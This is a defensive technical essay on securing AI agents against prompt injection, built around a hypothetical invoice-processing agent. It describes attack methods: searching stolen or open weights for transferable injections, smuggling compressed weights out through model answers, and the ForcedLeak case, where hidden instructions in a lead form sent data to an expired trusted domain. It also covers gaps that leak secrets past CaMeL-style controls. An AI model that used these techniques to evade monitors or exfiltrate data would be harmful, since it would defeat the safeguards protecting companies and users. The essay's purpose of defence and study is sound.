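The thief runs the search on their own computers, so the company sees only the emails the thief eventually sends. If each email independently had a 64 percent chance of working, the thief would need fewer than two on average, compared with 500 at the rate measured on Opus 5.

However, the agent's weights are only part of the system. A classifier that screens incoming emails is usually a separate model, and a thief without a copy of it has to test attack emails on the company's deployed classifier. A company that logs blocked emails therefore still gets some warning.

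Because the instances share their weights, a single email can also hijack many of them. For illustration, if all 200 read an email that works in 75 percent of contexts, the attacker can expect to hijack about 150. Running many instances therefore adds little protection unless their contexts differ in ways the thief can't predict.

### Agents built on open weights

Every attacker already has access to openly released weights, and RAND (2024) sees no value in securing particular copies of them.

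Training against injections doesn't change this if the trained model is also public. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that its training reduced the success of AgentDojo's standard attacks on Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7 percent to 2.2 percent. Those attacks were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker can download an open model and search for new ones. An open model can be more exposed than a stolen one in one respect, because the attacker can often download the undefended original too, which Yang and colleagues needed for their blending method.

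When a company privately fine-tunes an open model, the public original still gives an attacker a good approximation of the private version. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this for jailbreaks in *One Leak Away*, with an attacker who had the public model but could not query the fine-tuned versions. For each public model, they made jailbreaks with GCG and tried them on five fine-tuned descendants. Jailbreaks made on a model's own ancestor transferred significantly better than those made on unrelated models. The researchers could also predict from the public model's internal activity which jailbreaks would transfer.

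Open models also tend to do worse against attackers who don't use the weights. In *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, the same 16 black-box jailbreaks succeeded 36.8 percent of the time on open models and 26.5 percent on closed ones. But the open models also complied with 36.0 percent of the harmful requests without any attack, compared with 10.3 percent for the closed models. The difference is better evidence of how developers trained the models than of the danger of publishing weights.

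Open weights have one advantage for the defender, who can run the same searches as the attacker before deploying the agent. Yang and colleagues want developers to do this before every release, and *Claudini* proposes automated attack research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. A company that rents a closed model must rely on the provider's tests.

### How hard it is to steal weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system can probably withstand.

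| Level | Attacks it can probably withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
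| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | Operations that even the most advanced states rarely carry out |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, the organisation keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. SL3 adds a second, independent layer of security, along with software interfaces that let staff use the weights but make them hard to copy. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. RAND offers these lists as a starting point, not a complete standard. It also lists less secure extra copies as a route of attack, so a company that hosts a closed model on its own servers could become the easiest place to steal it from.

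Size gives some protection, because a frontier model takes up terabytes and a large transfer is easier to notice than a small one. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that compression could remove much of this protection. In their scenario, an intruder has already reached the weights on a provider's server and smuggles them out inside the model's ordinary answers to fake user accounts. The transfer takes

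T = (M × c) / (E × N × s) days,

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 terabytes), up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of up to 10 percent. At those upper limits, the formula gives the following times.

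| What the average user receives | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the provider has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the intruder each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1 percent. With text and images, the thief would succeed 89 percent of the time at that rate even without compression, so compression hardly matters. If *p* were 5 percent, compression would raise the chance of success from 0.2 percent to 83 percent. The benefit of compression depends heavily on *p*, which nobody outside the provider knows.

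The compression is less certain than the headline range of 16 to 100 times suggests. The method stores the weights at very low precision, and the thief later repairs the damage with additional training. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the weights from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 56.5 to 54.9. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model with much less repair training fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per parameter. The transfer times above assume 0.5 bits per parameter. The 160-fold compression figure for a 70-billion-parameter model is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and the researchers did not run full evaluations of that model.

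Compression also has a drawback for a thief who wants to attack running agents. After coarse storage and retraining, the recovered model closely resembles the original but is not an exact copy, so injections found on it would have to transfer to the original. The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that many would, but they did not test compressed models.

Attacking deployed agents would be an odd reason to steal a frontier model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, lists motives such as removing safety training, selling the model to another state and getting early access to an unreleased system, but does not include attacks on deployed agents. An invoice fraudster is more likely to benefit from someone else's theft, after the weights have been sold or leaked.

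### What a company can restore after a theft

A company can't revoke stolen weights as it can a stolen credential. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND says the structure of the weights might reveal. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make more copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

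Watermarks can help an owner find out where a leak began. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, recording the time and place of that copy. Adding the label took 0.1 seconds, and they could still read it without errors after fine-tuning the model. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately, and heavy compression would also disturb the weights. The owner needs the stolen weights to read the label, so it is of little use against a thief who keeps the copy private and only sends out emails.

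Changing the deployed model can make the thief's copy less useful, depending on how different the new model is, but reinstalling the same weights doesn't. Brown and colleagues also examined a defence that keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. This may slow a theft, although they describe a way around it. It can't stop prompt injections, because the rearranged model gives the same answers.

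The work on transfer suggests that many of the old injections would still work after the defender trains the model further, and the thief could keep using the stolen copy to look for new ones. Switching to an unrelated model gives more protection. The strings that Yang and colleagues developed on Mistral and Qwen models never worked on their Llama-based target, so a thief would probably have to start again as a black-box attacker. Injections that read like ordinary office policy may carry over better, and the thief can reuse the same search methods.

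For the company with the invoice agent, switching may mean renting a different model and testing the agent again. A developer that switches has to train a new model from scratch, and RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. The developer also has to close the route the thief used, or the new weights may be stolen too. Neither replacement stops the thief from using the stolen model for other purposes.

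A switch also requires somebody to know about the theft. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and a company that rents its model depends on the provider to discover and disclose the theft. The company therefore can't wait to learn of a theft before it limits what a hijacked instance can do.

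## Least privilege and the limits on what a hijacked agent can do

The damage a hijacked instance can do depends on its permissions, and a company can restrict those without knowing who has the weights or which injections work. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined least privilege as the principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The principle also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

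Two of their other design principles matter here. The first is to refuse every request that no rule permits. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions can let an attack through unnoticed. The second is to check every access, including those that look routine.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The company had given its compiler permission to write to the compiler's own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the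 billing records.

The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and Hardy traces the error to the moment the company gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the company and the user, but could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if they already had one.

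An agent that holds all of its user's permissions is a confused deputy. If the accounts manager connects the invoice agent to her own account, a supplier who has none of her permissions can use them by putting instructions in an email that the agent reads.

Common authorisation systems make it hard to avoid giving an agent more permission than its task needs. Under OAuth, a standard way to let software act on a user's account, permissions cover types of operation. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of a user who wants to transfer $100 to Bob. The agent receives permission to make transfers, which also lets it transfer money to anyone else.

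### Rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system in which ordinary code checks every tool call against a policy before the tool runs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example that the agent may send Slack messages only to Alice. Removing whole tools from the agent worked less well in the paper's tests, because if a task needs a tool to message one person, the agent can still use it to message everyone else.

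A general assistant's permissions depend on the task, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The language model can propose changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent adopts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison. Any change that widens the permissions needs approval.

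In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to Slack. The agent now needs to read emails and send Slack messages, so Progent asks for approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent restricts messages to that name without asking anyone.
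4. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Sending email would widen the policy, so the approver can refuse it even if the injection has fooled the language model.

The broadest policy that someone has approved determines how much protection there is. Between the second and third steps, the agent can send Slack messages to anyone.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, and the agent remained about as useful. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

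However, the approver in these tests accepted every request to widen the policy, which Shi and colleagues intended to represent a careless user. The 1.0 percent therefore depends on how well GPT-4o wrote policies while reading hostile text, and doesn't measure the guarantee. An attacker who knew about Progent would aim the injection at the policy writer. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent, and having a human review each request to widen it reduced the rate to zero.

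*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, the rules don't cover the agent's text output, and hostile tool results may lead to updates that loosen the policy. The approval step addresses the last problem, as long as the approver doesn't accept every update.

For the invoice agent, a programmer can write the policy once, and no language model has to change it. An essay published by O'Reilly gives a similar example, in which an agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors but needs human approval above $10,000. If an injection causes that agent to try to approve $1.2 million, the policy check rejects the request, whatever the model's reason. The request has to arrive as a tool call with separate fields for the vendor and the amount, because only another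 language model could interpret free text. The check also has to use the company's own records, since a forged email can state any balance.

### Permissions that expire

Even a narrow permission can last too long. The Frontier Model Forum recommends "adaptive least privilege", which means granting permissions only when a specific task requires them and revoking them immediately afterwards. An O'Reilly essay instead proposes tying permissions to single actions, since a general agent may summarise a file and query company data in the same session.

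The invoice agent could gain permission to file a draft payment only after the order lookup finds a matching open order, and lose that permission once it files the draft. An agent hijacked by an injection in an email that matches no order would then have no payment tool to use.

Frontier Model Forum points out that this is inconvenient for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. The user would have to grant the same permission every morning. A rule can renew it automatically, but then the agent effectively has a standing permission again, although a narrower one.

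### Sandboxes and outbound connections

Checks on tool calls work badly for tools that run code. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't see what the resulting program does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces on every program started inside it. NVIDIA considers three restrictions mandatory:

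- no network connections except to known destinations;
- no writing to files outside the agent's workspace;
- no writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The last restriction would have stopped the attack on Amp, the coding agent that could add commands to its own approved list. NVIDIA also recommends a virtual machine, because many lighter sandboxes share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there can let a program escape.

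The invoice agent has no general tool for running code, but its PDF converter opens files from strangers. A malicious PDF could exploit a bug in the converter without involving the model, and a sandbox limits that attack too.

NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, spent six months testing agents that ranged from coding tools to autonomous assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four failures that kept recurring:

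- Agents had no access control of their own. Several held individual users' credentials and answered any authorised user on the internal network, which made them confused deputies for the whole company.
- Tools allowed arbitrary code to run. Installing a software package or running tests can be enough, and a second model that reviews commands tends to accept both as normal work.
- Outbound connections were unrestricted, so attackers could send data out or control the machine directly.
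- Secrets were readable in the agent's environment. (Where to keep them instead belongs to the design of credentials.)

NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents tested or how often each failure occurred, so the list shows what experienced attackers look for more than how common these failures are. NVIDIA reports that where outbound limits were strict, the attackers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their results less reliable. They could still sometimes talk an agent into revealing secrets in the chat window, which is a permitted channel.

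A list of permitted destinations also needs maintenance. The O'Reilly essay recounts ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. The researchers hid instructions in a form for new sales leads. When an employee later asked the agent about the lead, it sent customer data to a web domain on Salesforce's trusted list. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

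### How much each layer stops

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures what several of these controls contribute, assuming that the attacker fully controls the agent's output. In the system it studies, one component proposes an action, another checks it against a policy, another carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. No component can both propose and approve an action, much as accounting departments don't let one employee do both.

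The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 legitimate tasks and 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a file's path in an unusual form.

| Configuration | Disguised commands allowed | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Check on the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full set of checks, approvals and logs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

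The sandbox accounts for the last drop and for all six refusals of legitimate tasks. The refusals happened because the policy allowed the agent to write to a temporary folder but the sandbox did not. A better configuration might therefore avoid some of them.

The 7.7 percent comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing also ran 94 of the commands on the real system. Of the 66 that properly tested the sandbox, 5 (7.6 percent) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the model had predicted success for five entirely different commands. Three of the real successes deleted files inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to write. Only one clearly escaped, by deleting a file on another disk volume. Jing also repeated the commands with the sandbox switched off, and in 88 valid comparisons, 45 commands ran only without the sandbox and none ran only with it.

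Jing also instructed three models to require approval before any dangerous action, to test whether a prompt could replace these controls. Claude Opus 5 allowed 89.8 percent of a smaller sample of disguised commands, and GPT-6 Astra allowed all of them. But Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that a hijacked agent would approve its own request. The models would do better than these figures in a company where a person answers those requests.

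The study is a preprint by one independent researcher who used a single Windows computer, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. Its finding about the order of the layers is more general, because a policy that checks the text of commands has to cover every way of writing them, while a sandbox acts on the file the program finally tries to change.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

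Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three properties in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who hijacks an agent with all three can make it read private data and send it out. Designers can use this combination as a quick check for dangerous agents before working out detailed permissions.

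Meta turned this into a design rule in its October 2025 post *Agents Rule of Two*. According to Frontier Model Forum's summary, no agent should have all three properties at once while defences against prompt injection remain immature. The Forum gives the example of an email assistant that can read strangers' messages, search the inbox and send mail. The designer could limit it to trusted senders, part of the inbox or approved recipients.

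The invoice agent has all three properties if it can answer emails. If the company removes the agent's outgoing mail and blocks every connection except those to the model, the order database and the payments system, the agent can no longer send secrets to an attacker, so it passes Willison's test. A forged invoice can still make it pay the wrong account, because that doesn't require leaking any private data. Similarly, the user in Hardy's example destroyed the billing records without learning anything from them.

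People often quote the Rule of Two with a broader third property that also covers changing records or systems. That version correctly rules out the invoice agent, but it still allows an agent that reads public bug reports and can delete files from a public code repository. This agent has only two of the properties because it has no private data, yet a hostile bug report could make it delete the whole project.

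Both tests can also miss a combination spread across several instances. One instance might read suppliers' emails and write notes, while another reads the notes, can access private data and sends email. The second instance passes only if the designer forgets that the notes may contain a stranger's text.

The trifecta helps find agents that could leak data. For other kinds of damage, the O'Reilly essay suggests listing every action an agent can take and asking what would happen if it took that action at the wrong time.

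### Human approval

Some actions are necessary but hard to undo, so designers often require a person to approve them. This works only if the person reads the requests. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles because people have to apply a protection routinely and correctly for it to work. NVIDIA warns that developers who face constant requests may start approving them without review, and the Frontier Model Forum worries about an illusion of oversight. Neither cites a measurement of how often this happens.

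The number of approval requests matters a lot. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a small burden, and for a single user it probably is. But if 200 instances each handled 100 emails a day, with one update per email, there would be 1,200 requests a day, which would take ten hours to review at 30 seconds each. The human reviewer who reduced Progent's attack success rate to zero was taking part in a security experiment, and a clerk near the end of those ten hours might do worse.

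A company can reduce the number of approval requests people must review by letting fixed rules decide ordinary cases. It can also block some actions so that nobody can approve them by mistake, and NVIDIA recommends keeping a list of sensitive files to block in this way. NVIDIA also advises against reusing earlier approvals, because an attacker could exploit a permission that someone granted for a good reason.

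An approval should also apply only to exactly what the person saw. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could get a file approved, change it and then run it. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the file's exact contents. Jing also made each approval valid only once. Before that change, the system had stopped only 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an old approval.

For the invoice agent, the clerk's approval should cover one payee, account number and amount. The screen should show those values next to the order and the bank details on file, both taken directly from the company's databases. If it shows only the model's summary, a hijacked instance can write whatever will persuade the clerk.

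### The invoice agent's permissions, before and after

The table compares a convenient first version of the invoice agent with one that follows least privilege. The amounts are invented for illustration.

| Activity | Broad permissions | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email | The whole accounts mailbox | The one email assigned to the instance |
| Opening attachments | A converter with the host's normal permissions | A sandboxed converter with no network access |
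| Looking up orders | Any query, including changes | Read-only, and only for the supplier that sent the email |
| Filing payments | Any payee and account; a clerk approves amounts above $10,000 | One open order, the account on file, no more than the unpaid balance; a clerk approves amounts above $10,000 |
| Changing bank details | Allowed | Not allowed; an employee calls the supplier first |
| Supplier notes | Read and write all | Read and write this supplier's only |
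| Sending email | Any text to any address | Standard replies to the address on file |
| Network connections | Unrestricted | The model, mail, order and payments servers only |
| Harness settings | Writable | Read-only |

The harness, not the model, has to identify the supplier from the email's verified address. The harness sends any email from an unknown address to an employee, which delays some legitimate invoices.

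David C suggests estimating the blast radius by assuming that the attacker can use the tools directly. With the broad permissions, one instance could file 30 payments an hour, each just under $10,000, to an account the attacker owns, for a total of about $2.4 million over eight hours. The attacker could also read the entire mailbox, copy every supplier's prices and bank details, and replace the account numbers on file so that later payments by uncompromised instances go to the wrong accounts.

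With least privilege, an outside fraudster can't send money to their own account. A hijacked instance can still pay genuine suppliers too early, which may cause a cash shortage but is often recoverable. It can leak one supplier's information, but only to that supplier's registered address. It can also write a false note, file a misleading draft or stop working.

A payment limit on each instance gives less protection when one attack can hijack many instances. If 200 instances can each pay out $50,000 a day, an attacker who hijacks them all with one email could divert up to $10 million a day. The payments system should therefore also enforce a limit for each supplier and one for all instances together.

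### Objections and remaining risks

The permissions a general assistant needs remain hard to predict. If a user asks it to "deal with" an email, the permissions it needs depend on what the email says, and the email is untrusted. Progent can pause and ask the user, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the email's instructions carried out. A designer can split a general assistant into several narrow agents, which is somewhat less convenient, or give it broad permissions and prevent it from taking irreversible actions.

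Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover agents that operate a screen, and suggest that a future policy might restrict clicks to the parts of the screen showing permitted applications. That would keep an agent out of other applications but wouldn't distinguish harmless buttons from harmful ones within a permitted application. Other limits still work, such as a sandbox that blocks connections to a bank's website whatever the agent clicks. The Frontier Model Forum also mentions a logged-out mode, in which an agent browses without the user's credentials, so a hijacked agent's clicks can't use the user's accounts. If a service offers a tool with named fields, the agent can use that instead of the screen, and the ordinary rules can apply again.

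The hardest problem to solve is abuse within the permissions the agent still has. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product among several valid choices. Every tool call is allowed, but the user gets a worse result. Similarly, a dishonest supplier with an open order could send the invoice agent a bill for goods it never delivered. The account is on file and the amount is within the balance, so the payment passes every rule in the table. The company can add a rule that requires a delivery record from the warehouse, but it can't write such a rule for a disputed discount or a question about quality. In those cases the model has to judge what the supplier has written, and the supplier can word it to influence the model's judgement.

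## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

Least privilege removes dangerous actions, but an injection can still influence which of the remaining actions an agent chooses. Other designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that chooses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the principle behind these designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings.

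The model may still follow planted instructions, as long as the software around it keeps them from having any effect.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to apply the principle. Each one gives up some of a general agent's flexibility.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into actions from a fixed list and never reads the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
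| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and can't add to the list | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a simple answer; a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools; another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | Falsify the values that the second model returns |
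| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on the untrusted data | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step but not the reply |

The paper illustrates map-reduce with an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can make the model count that file as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same result by writing a fake invoice.

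Context minimisation protects against hostile users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the request from the model's context, so the instructions are no longer there when the model states the price.

### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, carries values between them.

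Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to send a supplier a copy of an order, using the contact address in the supplier's latest email.

1. The privileged model requests the email. The orchestrator fetches it, stores the text under a name such as $EMAIL, and gives the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the contact address in $EMAIL.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the orchestrator stores as $ADDRESS.
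4. The privileged model asks the orchestrator to send the order to $ADDRESS. The orchestrator fills in the real address only when it makes the call.

An injection in the email may take over the quarantined model completely. But that model can only return text, which the privileged model never reads. In a variant of the pattern, the privileged model is allowed to read answers in a strict format, such as a number.

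The injection can still change the address, in which case the assistant would carry out exactly the steps the clerk wanted but send the order to a stranger. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) pointed out this flaw. Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it was new to him.

### An invoice's way through CaMeL

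DeepMind's solution, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which a custom interpreter runs. The interpreter also attaches a provenance label to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the label records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that takes the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

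If the company with the invoice agent used CaMeL, the privileged model might turn "pay the invoice in this email" into the following program:

```
invoice = read_attachment(email)
order_no, amount, account = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the order number, amount and account number", invoice)
order = look_up_order(order_no)
file_payment(order.supplier, account, amount)
```

1. The privileged model writes the program from the company's request and the tool descriptions, without having read the email.
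2. The interpreter runs the PDF converter and labels the resulting text as the supplier's.
3. The quarantined model extracts the three values. The interpreter gives them the supplier's label too, because they derive from the supplier's text.
4. The interpreter looks up the order.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs the company's policy, which allows only account numbers from the company's own records. This account number came from the PDF, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks a clerk.

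As written, this program cannot make any payment without a clerk. A better version would use the account number on file and take only the order number and amount from the PDF. The table shows what an attacker who controls the PDF could do to the first version, without and with labels.

| Content of the PDF | Two models, no labels | CaMeL with the company's policy |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger | No effect, because the program sends no email | No effect |
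| A false account number | The company pays the attacker | The interpreter refuses or asks a clerk |
| A false amount, with the correct account number | The company pays the wrong amount | The interpreter or clerk stops it only if another rule covers amounts |
| The number of a different open order | The company pays against the wrong order | The interpreter or clerk stops it only if another rule covers orders |

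If the clerk approves the false account number, CaMeL files the payment. The clerk can see from the label that the number came from the supplier's PDF, but not whether the supplier changed banks.

### How provenance labels combine

Most values in a real task derive from several others, so the interpreter needs a rule for combining labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give such rules for FIDES, a system from Microsoft. If a value *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then

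readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*).

When two pieces of data are combined, only people who may read both may read the result, and anyone who could have written either may have influenced it. In the simplest version, with only the labels "trusted" and "untrusted", the result is trusted only if all the data used to produce it is trusted.

The rule for readers prevents leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an agent uses private notes to answer an email. Without labels, an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its answer, which the plan then sends out. Labels mark any answer based on private notes as private, so a monitor can stop it. The interpreter, not the model, sets the labels, so an injection can't change them by manipulating the model.

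In FIDES, the result of a tool call inherits the labels of the call's arguments, even when the data comes from a trusted source. The order record in the invoice program comes from the company's own database, but it becomes untrusted because the program looked it up with a number from the PDF. This is reasonable, since the supplier chose which record came back. But the account number on file also becomes untrusted, so a strict policy would block a legitimate payment.

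The designer therefore needs an explicit exception, called an endorsement, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. For the invoice agent, ordinary code could endorse the order record after checking that the order is open and belongs to the supplier with the verified email address. A careless endorsement undoes the protection, so a security review should start with the endorsements.

FIDES's planning model works step by step, like an ordinary agent, whereas CaMeL's plans the whole task in advance. The software hides a tool's result from the planning model only if the result would make the context less trusted. The planning model can then query a quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer, for example by allowing only "yes" or "no" to whether an email contains a meeting request. Costa and colleagues argue that such an answer is too short to carry an injection,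 so a policy may let the planning model read it and continue.

### What the guarantee covers

A program's control flow is the choice and order of its steps, and its data flow is the movement of values between them. The dual-model pattern protects control flow. If the privileged model finishes its plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, that text can't add a tool call, but it can still supply values and affect which planned branches the program takes. CaMeL also protects data flow, but only where its policies restrict it. If a policy allows payments to any account, an attacker can still supply a false account number.

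Even control-flow protection depends on how narrow the plan is. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without its policies on a task in which the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file, and injections succeeded in two runs.

The full guarantee rests on several assumptions:

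- The user's request and the tool descriptions contain no text from an attacker. A user who pastes part of a web page into a request may break this assumption.
- Every source has the right label. Narisetty and colleagues, whose tests come up below, call this the trusted base of the whole approach and say that existing systems don't specify it well enough.
- The policies cover every harmful combination of action and data.
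- The interpreter tracks each value wherever it goes.

The design doesn't depend on the weights staying secret. A thief with a private copy can find text that makes the quarantined model return anything, but the design already assumes this can happen.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't fully meet the last assumption. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the flag as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in an outer loop that doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker who can't influence the program would have trouble exploiting the first gap, but a hijacked or careless privileged model could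 write a program that leaks secrets through it.

FIDES deliberately provides a weaker guarantee about secrets. It prevents direct flows, such as copying a confidential note into an email, but not indirect ones, in which an observer infers the secret from the agent's choice of tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered preventing both too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

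Garby and colleagues built a system, LLMbda, with a machine-checked proof that also covers indirect flows. A program can still leak a little information by failing to finish. For plans without endorsements, the proof holds even if an attacker controls the privileged model, provided that the tools label their sources correctly and check their inputs. This guarantee comes closest to covering the case where any instance may be hijacked.

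### What the protection costs on AgentDojo

Most of these designs were tested on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, travel bookings and a bank account. It has 97 user tasks, and the version Costa and colleagues used has 36 attacker goals. Each test places an injection in data the agent will read while working on the user's task. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

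The table compares the share of user tasks completed with and without protection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the original CaMeL result. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, and Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, on all four task groups. The FIDES figures are simple averages over the four groups.

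| System and model | Tasks | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original result, o3 | All, under attack | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL, Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, Hu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | All | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | All | 84.3% | 50.0% |

The other studies used an ordinary agent as the baseline, while Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with the same system without its policies. Their banking tests also cover only 16 tasks, repeated three times, so the 37.5 percent has a margin of error of more than 26 percentage points.

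Much of the spread in CaMeL's results probably comes from differences between the models, because the privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data. According to Hu and colleagues, the original paper reported only about 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their own figure was slightly lower because they allowed three attempts at each program instead of ten.

On GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. However, they had labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This isolates the mechanism but doesn't show how well a company would label its own data.

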